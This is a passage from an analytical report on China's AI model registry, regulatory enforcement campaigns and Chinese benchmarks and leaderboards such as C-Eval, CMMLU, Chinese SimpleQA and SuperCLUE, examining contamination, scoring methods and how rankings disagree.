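The counts of 305 and 1,509 must both have included models without a filing of their own. 36Kr's 305 is well above the 188 services that had completed filing three months later, and 1,509 is about three times the registry's total for July 2025. The extra models could be research projects, industrial models that the public never uses, or separate versions of one family. DeepSeek V4, for example, could count as one family, two sizes or five dated releases, depending on the counting rule.

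The China Daily article gives no criteria for what counted as a model in its totals of 1,509 for China and 3,755 worldwide. There must have been some threshold, because Hugging Face alone hosts far more than 3,755 sets of weights if every fine-tuned copy counts. China's 40% share is hard to interpret without knowing that threshold. A Chinese institute would find obscure Chinese models more easily than obscure Brazilian ones, and that alone would raise China's share. Epoch AI's list of notable models is much shorter but has published criteria.

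### Products outside the rules

The registry's totals also exclude products that should have gone through the procedure but didn't. The best evidence of these products comes from enforcement. In April 2026, the CAC began a campaign against abuses in AI applications, and the first target it named was failure to file or register. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Only 1,586 services and applications had official clearance at the end of June, so officials had acted against nearly nine products for every one with clearance.

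Some of the 14,000 offending products may have been properly filed, because the campaign also targeted weak safety filters, the planting of misleading data for AI systems to pick up, and missing labels on AI-generated content. The CAC published no breakdown. Many of the products were probably agents rather than models, and an agent in this context can be little more than a chatbot character someone has set up on a larger company's platform.

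The 2025 campaign supports the same conclusion. Its first phase dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*. Shanghai took down about 2,700 agents in the campaign's first weeks, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). If the national total includes Shanghai's agents, they made up most of it.

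The rise from 3,500 to 14,000 could reflect more illegal products, harder-working inspectors or a broader definition of a product. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) gives a figure of only about 2,400 websites and apps for the second phase of the 2026 campaign. By then officials had turned to harmful content such as fake disaster footage and violent cartoons for children, so the lower figure isn't evidence that companies had begun to comply.

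The registration figures are better evidence of compliance. Local offices registered 68 applications in May and June 2026, 133 in July and August, and 224 in September and October. Full filings barely grew over the same six months, from 120 to 133 per two-month period. In November, a Yicai headline reported a batch of 106 registrations from Beijing alone.

The campaign is a more likely cause of that pattern than a sudden boom in app development. Huawei added a special check of filings to its app store during the first phase, which gave developers an immediate reason to complete their filings. Many of the applications registered that autumn had probably been running for months.

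## What do C-Eval and other Chinese exam benchmarks measure?

Unlike the CAC list, tests can measure a model's ability. When Chinese companies launched their first chatbots in 2023, most good tests were in English. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University and two universities outside mainland China built a test called C-Eval from Chinese exam papers. Chinese developers still report scores on it.

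### How C-Eval works

C-Eval has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects (Huang, Bai and colleagues, *C-EVAL*, 2023). About a fifth come from middle-school and high-school exams, 45% are at college level, and the remaining third come from professional exams, such as those for doctors, tax accountants and tour guides. Some subjects are political, including Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought, so part of a model's score depends on giving the answers a Chinese examiner expects.

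Most of C-Eval's questions come from mock exams publicly available online. Others come from past university papers shared by students, and about 2,000 are practice questions for the graduate entrance exam, which a commercial website let the researchers use. Huang and colleagues avoided the official national exams because copies are all over the web and probably in models' training data. They also took most questions from PDF and Word files, which they thought less likely than web pages to end up in training data.

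Eight mathematics, physics and chemistry subjects form a harder subset called C-Eval Hard.

Each question has four options and one right answer, so a model that guesses every time should score about 25%. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, then

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

A score of 44% therefore corresponds to knowing only about 25% of the answers.

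The researchers divided the questions into three sets. Five questions per subject serve as solved examples for prompts. Another 1,346, with public answers, form a validation set for developers to use while adjusting a model. The other 12,342 form the test set, for which the researchers published the questions but not the answers.

To get a test score, a developer uploaded its model's answers to the C-Eval website, which marked them automatically. C-Eval allowed up to five submissions a day and showed each score privately. Developers had to request a place on the public leaderboard through a separate form.

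This arrangement ended on 26 July 2025, when the team stopped maintaining the leaderboard and released the test set, according to a notice on C-Eval's *Leaderboard* page. Since then, developers have scored their own models on the test.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In the original results, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 66.4% without solved examples in the prompt, and ChatGPT scored 51.0%. The best Chinese model tested, Tsinghua's GLM-130B, scored 44.0%. On C-Eval Hard, GPT-4 scored 53.3%, while GLM-130B scored 30.7%, which is not far above chance. The comparison is a poor guide to how far behind China was in 2023, because it left out the commercial models of Baidu, Alibaba and iFlytek. Huang and colleagues did not have permission to test those models and publish the results.

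Scores have since bunched near the top. DeepSeek reported 92.1 for the base model of V4-Flash and 93.1 for that of V4-Pro, although V4-Pro has nearly four times as many active parameters. (A base model has been pre-trained but not post-trained.) A newer base model scored 92.1, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The highest scores on LLM Stats' *C-Eval* page, which lists results for 17 models, are 93.3 for Qwen3.6 Plus, 93.0 for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and 92.5 for the base model of Kimi K2.

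The one-point gap between V4-Flash and V4-Pro may be noise. At an accuracy of 93%, the standard error is about 0.2 points on C-Eval's 12,342 test questions and 0.7 points on its 1,346 validation questions, so the gap would probably be real on the test set but could easily be luck on the validation set.

C-Eval scores no longer distinguish the leading models, though they can still reveal a weak one. Harder tests show larger differences between the same models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro base model scored 2.7 points higher than the V3.2 base model on C-Eval, but 8.0 points higher (73.5 versus 65.5) on MMLU-Pro, a difficult English exam benchmark.

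### CMMLU and Chinese SimpleQA

CMMLU appeared a month after C-Eval and has the same four-option format. Its 67 subjects include 16 that are specific to China and some, such as Chinese food culture and driving rules, that rarely come up in standard exams. The developers checked a sample and estimated that about 2% of questions had a wrong answer key or no correct option. They published all the answers from the start.

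CMMLU is now about as saturated as C-Eval. The base models of V4-Flash and V4-Pro scored 90.4 and 90.8, a gap that could be due to chance.

Chinese SimpleQA has no multiple-choice options. Alibaba's shopping division built it in 2024 as a counterpart to SimpleQA, OpenAI's English test of short factual questions. He, Li and colleagues (2024, *Chinese SimpleQA*) had GPT-4o draft 10,000 questions and answers from encyclopedia articles and similar texts. They discarded every question that four strong models all answered correctly, then used software to remove ambiguous or doubtful ones. Two people independently researched the answer to each remaining question, and a third settled disagreements. About 3,000 questions remained.

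| | C-Eval | CMMLU | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 13,948 | 11,528 | 3,000 |
| Coverage | 52 subjects | 67 subjects | 99 subtopics |
| Answer format | One of four options | One of four options | A few words |
| Public answers | Validation set since 2023, test set since July 2025 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
| Best score in first results | 68.7 (GPT-4, with five examples) | 71.0 (GPT-4) | 63.8 (OpenAI's o1-preview) |
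| High score in 2026 | 93.3 (Qwen3.6 Plus) | 90.8 (V4-Pro base) | 85.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

A model taking Chinese SimpleQA can also decline to answer. He and colleagues combined the share of all questions answered correctly, *c*, with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, *a*, into one figure:

F = 2*ca* / (*c* + *a*)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo answered almost the same share of questions correctly, 46.2% and 45.6%. But Claude declined to answer more often and was wrong on only 26.4% of the questions, compared with 40.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, so its F-score was higher, at 53.5 versus 49.1. On C-Eval, declining to answer never scores better than guessing.

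Chinese SimpleQA still separates some leading models. *DeepSeek-V4* reports scores of 85.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.4 for V4-Pro, well ahead of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, which all scored between 75.0 and 76.8. The benchmark has 3,000 questions, so the small gaps among those four are weak evidence of which is better. Without extended reasoning, V4-Pro scored only 75.8.

### Translated tests and Chinese tests

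Some questions in Chinese exam benchmarks have nothing to do with China. In one C-Eval economics question, the model has to complete the sentence "The further the Lorenz curve bends toward the horizontal axis, …". The correct option, which an economics student in any country could pick, is that the Gini coefficient is larger and incomes are more unequal.

The question "In what year did Zhu Qizhen take the throne?" requires knowledge of Chinese history. Zhu was a Ming emperor who came to power in 1435, lost the throne after the Mongols captured him, and regained it in 1457. Chinese SimpleQA gives this as an example of a question to reject, because it has two correct answers. Asking when he *first* took the throne would fix it.

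An English test keeps its subject matter when it is translated into Chinese, so a question about American law is still about American law. DeepSeek tested three base models on MMLU, a well-known English exam benchmark, and on MMMLU, a translation of it into 14 languages. Each model's two scores were within 0.2 points of each other. For models this fluent, a translated test adds little to the English original, and it can't measure knowledge of Chinese history or law.

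Models can therefore change places when the questions are about China. ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k ranked 12th on the English SimpleQA and second on the Chinese one, while GPT-4 fell from third to ninth. These shifts could come from the language, the subject matter or both. The results by topic within Chinese SimpleQA are more informative, because every question is in Chinese:

| F-score | Chinese culture | Engineering and technology | Society | All questions |
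|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 45.7 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 67.9 |
| Doubao-pro-32k | 61.8 | 69.0 | 64.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4 | 65.1 | 68.6 | 59.7 |
| Moonshot's moonshot-v1-8k | 49.8 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 50.1 |

o1-preview came first overall partly because only 11% of the questions were about Chinese culture. Doubao led by 16 points on those and trailed by an average of about 4.7 on the rest. If Chinese culture had made up more than about 22% of the test, Doubao would have won, without any change to either model.

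The advantage persists in newer models. V4-Pro trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 17.7 points on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the English test, but by only 1.5 on Chinese SimpleQA. Neither kind of test is neutral between Chinese and American models. A Chinese school choosing a tutoring system should prefer the test written in Chinese. But that test can mislead someone estimating how far Chinese labs lag behind American ones, because it rewards local knowledge that American developers have less reason to pursue.

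### Leaked questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. In *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) looked for contamination in six benchmarks, including C-Eval. They inserted the correct answer into each question, searched for that sentence on Bing, and checked whether the pages they found were in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. They counted a question as contaminated if a page contained a close match.

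A study of six benchmarks found 45.8% of C-Eval's validation questions in Common Crawl, and 40.6% with their answers. The 45.8% rate was the highest of the six, well above MMLU's 29.1%. C-Eval took its questions from mock exams and PDFs, but this evidently did not keep them off the web, since students and teachers share practice questions too.

Li and colleagues then compared five small models' scores on the clean questions and on those that had leaked with their answers.

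| Model | Clean questions | Leaked with answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 67.2% | 81.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.2% | 62.9% | +6.7 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 55.1% | 58.9% | +3.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | 31.4% | 33.6% | +2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.2% | 46.1% | −1.1 |

The first three are Chinese models, and the other two had little Chinese in their training data. If the leaked questions were simply easier, Llama and Mistral should have done much better on them too. Memorisation is therefore the most likely explanation for most of Yi's gain, but it isn't certain, because popular practice questions may cover material that Chinese models know well from other sources.

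Leaked questions raised total scores by less than the 14-point gap. Yi's scores on the clean questions and on all the contaminated ones imply about 73% overall, compared with 67.2% on the clean ones alone. Leaks therefore added at most about six points to Yi's score and two or three to Qwen's. That was enough to change the order of models in 2023, but not to explain a rise from 44% to 93%.

In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues at Fudan University (2025) built a private bank of more than 220,000 questions from Chinese university exams and drew a fresh sample of 1,000 for each test. They also looked for signs that models had memorised older public benchmarks, including C-Eval, by blanking out parts of the questions and giving each model three attempts to fill them in. They concluded that the public benchmarks were severely contaminated and that their rankings differed from those based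 on the private bank.

Chinese models did very well on the private questions too. Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro scored 93.7, DeepSeek-R1 91.2 and Qwen3-235B 90.3, while GPT-5 scored 87.9. This is good evidence that leaked benchmark questions are not the main reason for Chinese models' high marks on Chinese exams. It isn't conclusive, because the private questions came from real exam papers, some of which may also be online. Newly written competition problems are a stricter check.

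### Practice, prompts and selective reporting

A developer can also train a model on thousands of exam questions that aren't in C-Eval, and a search for leaked C-Eval questions wouldn't detect this. Few people would call it cheating, since students prepare the same way. But the model may learn the typical wording of Chinese exam questions and the facts examiners favour, and so improve more on exams than on other tasks.

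Prompts can change scores by several points. Mixtral-8x7B, a French model, scored 47.3% on C-Eval's validation set with no solved examples in the prompt and 54.6% with five, according to *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024). With the same five examples, it scored only 50.3% on the test set, so the choice of question set also mattered.

Changing the prompt can reverse the order of two models. In Huang and colleagues' results, GLM-130B scored 44.0% and Anthropic's Claude-instant 40.6% when the prompt contained no examples. With five examples, GLM-130B scored 40.3% and Claude-instant 45.9%. When the examples included worked reasoning, GLM-130B fell to 28.8%, barely better than guessing.

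Some of these effects come from the marking software. When CMMLU's developers told one model, Xverse, to reason step by step, the software failed to find an answer in nearly 20% more of its responses. Better software could have raised Xverse's score without any change to the model.

C-Eval's submission rules also let developers submit many versions privately and publish only the best. If ten versions were equally good and scored around 70%, luck alone would typically put the best no more than 0.6 points above their average on the full test set. The larger problem is that disappointing models never appeared on the leaderboard, so its average was a poor estimate of how good Chinese models generally were.

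### What hidden answers could protect

Keeping the test answers secret stopped models from memorising C-Eval's answer key, but it gave much less protection against a developer who could download the questions and have people or a stronger model answer them. For example, in 2023 a company could have trained a model on GPT-4's answers to all 12,342 test questions. That model might have scored close to GPT-4's 68.7%, even if it was far worse at everything else.

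The C-Eval website also revealed some information about the answers, because it gave users their accuracy in each subject. Someone who changed one answer per subject between submissions could see which changes were right. At five submissions a day, they could have reconstructed most of the answer key within a year, although paying a few experts to answer the questions would have been quicker.

Li and colleagues observed that independent testing platforms used C-Eval's validation set because they needed answers to mark against, and the test set's answers were secret. Many published C-Eval scores therefore came from the part of the benchmark that had no protection.

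The test set's answers were released in July 2025, so even they may be in the training data of models trained after that. The release can't explain the first scores above 90, though, because Moonshot had released Kimi K2, whose base model scored 92.5, about two weeks earlier.

Private questions offer better protection, unless the model runs on its developer's servers. The developer then receives every question during the test and could save them for training. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing 1,000 new questions for each test from a bank of more than 200,000.

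### What a high score is evidence of

A high score on C-Eval or CMMLU is good evidence that a model reads Chinese well, knows much of what Chinese schools and universities teach, and can apply that knowledge to short questions. These abilities matter for tutoring, answering questions about Chinese law, and many office tasks. A developer can also use the scores to compare its own base models, provided it keeps the prompt and question set the same.

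Stored knowledge matters less when a model can look things up. In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4o led Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, by 42.4 points on Chinese SimpleQA without web search, but by only 9.3 points with it. The test without search therefore exaggerates the difference users would notice between chatbots connected to a search engine.

Exam scores are weak evidence of how well a model does agentic work, in which it uses tools and carries out a task over many steps. A model with a 93% chance of getting each step right, and no way to correct mistakes, would complete a 50-step task less than 3% of the time. In practice, an agent can notice and fix errors, but multiple-choice exams don't test that skill. Huang and colleagues listed calling other software among the abilities that C-Eval leaves out.

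These exams test research ability even less, because an examiner has already chosen the question and knows the answer. On the Fudan group's private exam questions, which test knowledge of Chinese university courses, DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.4 and beat GPT-5, a generally stronger model that OpenAI released eight months later. GPT-5 was much better at long programming tasks.

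## How do SuperCLUE and other Chinese leaderboards rank models?

The Chinese group CLUE, which had published a language benchmark of the same name in 2020, created SuperCLUE in 2023 to test how well models answer open questions. People mostly ask chatbots questions of this kind, whereas C-Eval and similar exams consist of short questions with one right answer. Chinese companies and news sites still quote SuperCLUE's rankings, although its current tests have little in common with the original ones.

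### The original SuperCLUE

*SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes three linked tests. Seven of the ten researchers worked at CLUE and the other three at Westlake University in Hangzhou.

SuperCLUE began with the LangYa Leaderboard, a Chinese voting site similar to Chatbot Arena that collected about 9,900 votes. The researchers sorted users' questions into ten categories, including small talk, role-playing, coding and safety, and assembled 30 open-ended questions for each. They wrote a follow-up to every question, bringing the total to 600. GPT-3.5 then turned the 300 initial questions into multiple-choice ones, which human reviewers corrected over three rounds.

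GPT-4 graded the answers to the open-ended questions by comparing each model's answer with ChatGPT's and either picking the better one or declaring a tie. A model's score was the share of comparisons it won or tied. People also graded a subset of the answers, and across models, the correlation between their average scores and GPT-4's was 0.80. This is good evidence that GPT-4 put the models in roughly the right order, but GPT-4 could still have misjudged many individual answers, because errors partly cancel out in an average.

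GPT-4 graded its own answers as well as those of other models. It won or tied 94.6% of its comparisons, while MiniMax's model, the best Chinese one, won or tied 57.9%. Some of that gap may come from GPT-4 favoring its own style. On the multiple-choice questions, which need no judge, GPT-4's lead was smaller, at 70.7% to 60.7%.

Xu and colleagues tested eleven models, eight of them Chinese, but couldn't get enough access to Baidu's, 360's and iFlytek's models to put them on the voting site.

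### Multiple-choice scores and human preferences

Xu and colleagues concluded that multiple-choice scores alone don't reflect what users prefer. Seven of the eight Chinese models scored between 55.7% and 60.7% on the multiple-choice questions. Those seven scored between 28.9% and 65.3% on the same questions in open-ended form.

The format only partly explains the narrow range. With 300 questions and a score near 57%, the standard error is about 2.9 points, so the test was also too small to separate most of these models. A longer test might have separated more of them.

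The researchers then correlated each test's scores with the voting site's results, using only the five Chinese models that users had rated. The second column below adds Claude-instant and RWKV-world-7B, the two other models with user ratings, using the scores in the paper.

| Test | Correlation with users' votes, five Chinese models | Same, all seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.80 | 0.40 |
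| Open opening questions | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Open follow-up questions | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Multiple choice is the worst predictor in both columns, which supports the paper's conclusion. The size of the difference is very uncertain because one unusual model can change it a lot. RWKV scored 19.7% on the multiple-choice questions, worse than guessing, and came last on the open-ended ones. Users still rated it above two Chinese models that scored higher on both.

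The votes are also a noisy standard. A tie counted as a success for both models, and the seven models' average success rate was about 80%. If the models were compared only with each other, and all equally often, about 60% of the votes must have been ties.

Xu and colleagues got their highest correlation, 0.94, by weighting the multiple-choice score at 0.49 and the follow-up score at 0.51. They chose those weights to fit the same five models, so the correlation probably overstates how well the combined score would predict users' opinion of a sixth model.

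### What SuperCLUE measures now

By July 2026 small talk and role-playing had gone. That month's general ranking covered 12 Chinese models, as the Chinese technology news site 快科技 reported in *中文大模型谁最强？千问第一 DeepSeek未进前三* (2026). The total was a weighted average of six parts:

total = 0.25 × agentic coding + 0.18 × mathematics + 0.16 × science + 0.16 × following precise instructions + 0.16 × avoiding made-up facts + 0.09 × planning

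Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max came first with 71.48 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 second with 70.68. K3 had the better coding score, 75.79 to 68.42, but did worse on the other parts combined. If coding had counted for more than about 32% of the total, with the other weights reduced in proportion, K3 would have won. No weight for coding is obviously correct, so the order of these two models depended partly on the weights CLUE chose.

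CLUE published another ranking in November. According to 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第1 中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026), Qwen4-Max scored 61.61, Kimi K3.1 Pro 61.46 and Tencent's Hy4 61.01. CLUE treats models within one point of each other as tied, so all three were joint first in China.

SuperCLUE totals are comparable only within one edition, because the test changes. The best Chinese score was ten points lower in November than in July, but the November test was almost certainly harder. Qwen4-Max's November score was 18.39 points above that of its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, which must therefore have scored 43.22. In July, a model called Qwen3.8-Max had scored 71.48. The two Qwen3.8-Max models may be slightly different versions, but that is unlikely to explain a 28-point drop. The November edition also scored models on very long texts, which was not one of July's six parts.

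Even within an edition, the one-point margin for ties looks too narrow. Every coding figure in 快科技's November article is a multiple of 1/26, so the coding part probably had 26 tasks. For example, Qwen4-Max and Hy4 both scored 57.69% (15/26), up 15.38 points (4/26). If coding still made up a quarter of the total, one extra success would add 0.96 points, nearly the whole margin for a tie. On so few tasks, a model with a true success rate of 58% could easily score between 48% and 67%.

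Time limits also affect scores. Qwen3.8-Max-0902 ran out of time on 69% of the coding tests, whereas Qwen4-Max finished them all, so some of the improvement may be in speed rather than code quality. Users benefit from speed too, but a lab with slow servers could get a worse score for the same model.

The November results also provide outside evidence for Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max costs less per task than its predecessor. Alibaba measured a 62% drop on an internal test. On SuperCLUE's questions, the cost fell by about 87%, to 1.90 yuan each, so the size of the saving evidently depends on the tasks.

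### Who runs the rankings, and who pays

In 2023 Xu and colleagues promised to release their benchmark on CLUE's website. Less is public about the current version. TMTPost's *大模型榜单，能不能信？* (2026) called SuperCLUE relatively neutral because an independent organisation runs it, but noted that it sets its own weights and scoring rules and has limited transparency. The two 快科技 articles give scores but no sample questions, and no information on who or what now grades the open-ended answers.

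The main text of the 2023 paper names no funder, but Xu and colleagues wrote that they planned to offer evaluation services, and the natural customers include the companies in the ranking. This gives CLUE a reason to avoid offending developers, though it isn't evidence that anyone has bought a better place. Frequent rankings in many categories also give more developers something to advertise.

Two of the best-known alternatives belong to organisations that build models themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass. Its core is free software that runs models on a large collection of existing benchmarks under the same settings. Outsiders can rerun many of the tests, which makes OpenCompass the easiest of the Chinese rankings to check. But the questions in many of its benchmarks are public, so contamination is a risk, as it is for C-Eval. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence,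 which announced WuDao 2.0, runs FlagEval. It combines automatic scoring with human grading.

The University of Hong Kong's business school has no well-known model of its own to promote. Its *Evaluation Strategy* describes using automatic marking, AI judges and human experts, depending on the task. Its *Natural Language Proficiency Ranking (LLM-as-a-judge)* describes an early ranking for which the school trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare 14 models' answers in pairs, then converted the results into Elo ratings.

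| Ranking | Operator | Method | Openness | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCLUE | CLUE | Weighted total of several parts; GPT-4 graded open answers in 2023 | Scores public, limited detail on rules | May sell evaluation services to developers it ranks |
| OpenCompass | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Many benchmarks run with shared software | Software and many questions public | Ranks the laboratory's own Intern models |
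| FlagEval | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Automatic scoring and human grading | Results public, some questions private | The academy also builds models |
| Hong Kong rankings | University of Hong Kong business school, with partners | Automatic marking, AI judges and human experts | Rankings and reports public | One 2026 co-author works for a technology company |

Foreign evaluators have conflicts of interest too. Alter's *“跑高分”不等于“能交付”* (2026), an essay on TMTPost, cites Surge AI, an American company that checked 500 votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI sells expert grading and training data to AI laboratories, so it gains when people lose faith in public votes. The criticism may still be right. One winning answer in the sample wrongly claimed that a 9-inch round cake tin is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one.

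### Do Chinese leaderboards favour Chinese models?

The published results give little support to the suspicion that Chinese evaluators grade Chinese models generously. GPT-4 easily came first on the original SuperCLUE, even on the questions that needed no judge. An evaluator could also favour Chinese models by choosing questions that suit them or by leaving out strong foreign models.

Two Hong Kong rankings from around the time of GPT-5's release in August 2025 had different winners. *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, tested reasoning that involves images as well as text. GPT-5 in "Thinking" mode came first with 91%, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, scored 85%. Seven of the top ten entries were American, which suggests that the ranking did not strongly favor Chinese models.

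The ranking is limited evidence of how well models understand images. One entry, at 76%, appears to be Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which accepts only text, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepts images, scored 75%. Either the researchers described the images to some models in words, or a model could answer many of the questions without the images.

For text-only reasoning, the same group compared 36 models and ranked Doubao 1.5 Pro first overall and GPT-5 second. However, Jiang, Lu and colleagues' *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese-language Contexts* shows that Doubao ran in "Thinking" mode, while GPT-5 ran in "Auto", which sets the thinking time automatically. In the image ranking, GPT-5 scored 91% in "Thinking" mode and 85% in "Auto", the same as Doubao. A six-point gap between two modes of the same product could easily change which country's model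 ranks first.

Doubao also ranked first overall without leading either of the two parts that the researchers singled out. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on basic logic, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on reasoning about situations. This isn't suspicious, because a consistent model can have a higher total than models that excel in one area, but "best at reasoning in Chinese" would overstate the result.

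Language and content seem to affect rankings more than generous grading does. *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models*, an earlier comparison by Jiang, Li and Miao, used both human and AI judges and ranked Baidu's Ernie Bot 4 first in Chinese and GPT-4 Turbo first in English. The result could reflect a real advantage in Chinese, as with the culture questions in Chinese SimpleQA, or judges who were used to the style of Chinese chatbots.

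An evaluator's choice of what to test can also favour domestic models. For a 2026 ranking of 28 models that understand images, the Hong Kong group wrote its own questions on perception, reasoning, aesthetic judgement, and safety and responsibility. *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告* (Jiang et al., 2026) reported that foreign models were markedly better at logical reasoning, while Chinese models did very well on safety and compliance in Chinese settings. Chinese developers have to train for this compliance to pass the CAC's filing procedure. Including it is reasonable in a guide for Chinese companies, but it makes the total score a less suitable measure of technical progress.

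The remaining suspicion, that evaluators leave out foreign models, applies to the coverage of SuperCLUE in 2026. The July ranking that 快科技 reported included only Chinese models, and its November article names the three joint leaders in China but gives no foreign scores. These results may be fair to the models listed, but they don't show how the leaders compare with American models.

### A "No. 1 in China" claim

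On 12 January 2026 the Hong Kong-listed company SenseTime announced that its SenseNova V6.5 Pro had ranked first in China, with 75.35 points, in SuperCLUE's December test of models that work with images. SenseTime (2026) said the model had beaten its Chinese rivals Doubao-seed-1.6-vision, ERNIE-5.0 and Qwen3 but didn't give their scores, so the announcement doesn't show how large the lead was.

The company also omitted SenseNova's worldwide place, the number of models in the test and the top score. SenseNova was probably not first in the world, or SenseTime would have advertised it. SenseTime's statement that Chinese models were "rapidly narrowing the gap with leading international models" also suggests this. It added that SenseNova was the only Chinese model to exceed the average of the leading models in visual reasoning, but SenseNova could have done so and still scored below several of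 them.

The announcement names one reference point, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. SenseTime wrote that some Chinese models matched it in basic cognition, which covers tasks such as describing objects and reading text in a picture. It made no such claim for reasoning or the total score, so Gemini 3.0 Pro was very likely ahead overall, but SenseTime did not give the margin.

SenseNova ranked first among Chinese models in six of the 20 sub-tasks. Its scientific reasoning score of 79.17 matches 19 correct answers out of 24. If the sub-task had only 24 questions, each was worth more than four points, and several of the six first places could be due to luck. The total score is more reliable because it combines all 20 sub-tasks.

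The claim "No. 1 in China" can fairly be read as meaning that SenseNova had the highest score of the Chinese models CLUE tested on one set of image tasks in December 2025. That is a respectable result, but the announcement doesn't show where the model ranks worldwide, which could be second or twelfth.

### Why lists disagree about the same models

Comparing how two leaderboards order only the Chinese models is a good way to see how much a ranking depends on its design. The table sets SuperCLUE's November ranking beside the index of Artificial Analysis, an American testing firm, as it stood on 8 December 2026. The Artificial Analysis places come from *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

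| Model | SuperCLUE, 18 November | Artificial Analysis, 8 December |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | 61.61, joint first in China | 15th in the world, third in China |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 61.46, joint first in China | 13th in the world, second in China |
| Hy4 | 61.01, joint first in China | Outside the world's top 20 |
| MiniMax M4 | Not yet released | 12th in the world, first in China |

M4 is missing from the earlier list because MiniMax did not release it until 3 December. Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro are close together on both lists, so their reversed order means little. The main difference between the lists is Hy4's rank: it tied for first among Chinese models on one and fell behind at least five of them on the other.

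The choice of tasks probably explains much of this. Hy4 led Chinese models on SuperCLUE in handling very long texts (88.86) and following precise instructions (50.00). Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index on 27 October, in which four complex agentic tasks make up 55% of the total and programming and scientific research get more weight than before. A model that is unusually good with long documents gains less from that mix.

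This can't be the whole explanation, because Hy4 and Qwen4-Max had identical scores on SuperCLUE's own agentic coding test. But the test had about 26 tasks, so it could easily have missed a real difference between them.

Language may contribute too. SuperCLUE tests ability in Chinese, while the international indexes rely heavily on English material. To separate the effect of language from that of the tasks, someone would have to translate one of the tests and run the same models on both versions.

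Artificial Analysis raised the weight of tests with unpublished questions or answers from 45% to 60%, which makes it harder for models to benefit from training on the test. 虎嗅网 suggested this as a reason some Chinese models ranked low. It might explain why a model does worse on the new version than on the old one. It would explain Hy4's good result on SuperCLUE only if CLUE's questions had leaked, and there is no evidence that they had.

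Test versions matter as much as model versions. In late October, Alter quoted a score of 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index, almost certainly from a version of the index that was about to be replaced. By December, the same model had a score of 47. Plotting the two scores on one graph would wrongly suggest that the model had got worse.

The software used to run a model can also change the rankings. Kimi K3 beat Qwen3.8-Max on SuperCLUE's coding tasks in July, but Qwen3.8-Max led by 20.6% to 13.3% on sudo L7, Surge AI's test of 60 advanced programming tasks. Alter pointed out that Surge AI ran Qwen in Alibaba's own coding tool but ran Kimi, GLM and the preview version of Hy4 in a third-party one. The lead is only four or five tasks, and the difference in tools may explain some of it.

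A Chinese measure of office work produced another reversal. On 3 December, the American Vals Index scored Qwen4-Max at 61.66% and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 60.88%. A day later, the Chinese Knowledge Work Intelligence Index (CKII) put Kimi ahead, 49.93 to 44.58. 网易's *中国AI被美国榜单坑惨了！换张中国考卷，千问、Kimi排名当场反转* (2026) presented the reversal as proof that American tests misjudge Chinese AI.

The two tests cover different work. Vals weights finance at 52.3%, coding at 36.6%, law at 7.8% and tax at 3.3%, in line with those industries' shares of the American economy. In one finance question, the model must use an American health insurer's accounts to work out whether the insurer owes customers a refund. An analyst at a Chinese insurer would need to know different rules. Vals also has no separate category for manufacturing, which makes up 26.6% of China's economy.

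But the headline overstates the significance of the reversal. Qwen led by only 0.78 points on Vals, so the results may amount to a clear win for Kimi on one test and a tie on the other. Both models are Chinese, so their order can't show that an American test is unfair to Chinese models as a group. The article is also promotional in tone, and the company behind CKII sells task design, data labelling and model evaluation.

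Leaderboards agree more when they measure similar things. In the week after SuperCLUE's July test, Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth and K3 13th on Arena's overall list, the same order as in SuperCLUE's total. On Arena's list for building web pages, K3 ranked second and Qwen fourth, the same order as in SuperCLUE's coding section. The Arena rankings come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (August 2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. Because Arena uses votes and SuperCLUE uses fixed tasks, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two similar tests would be.

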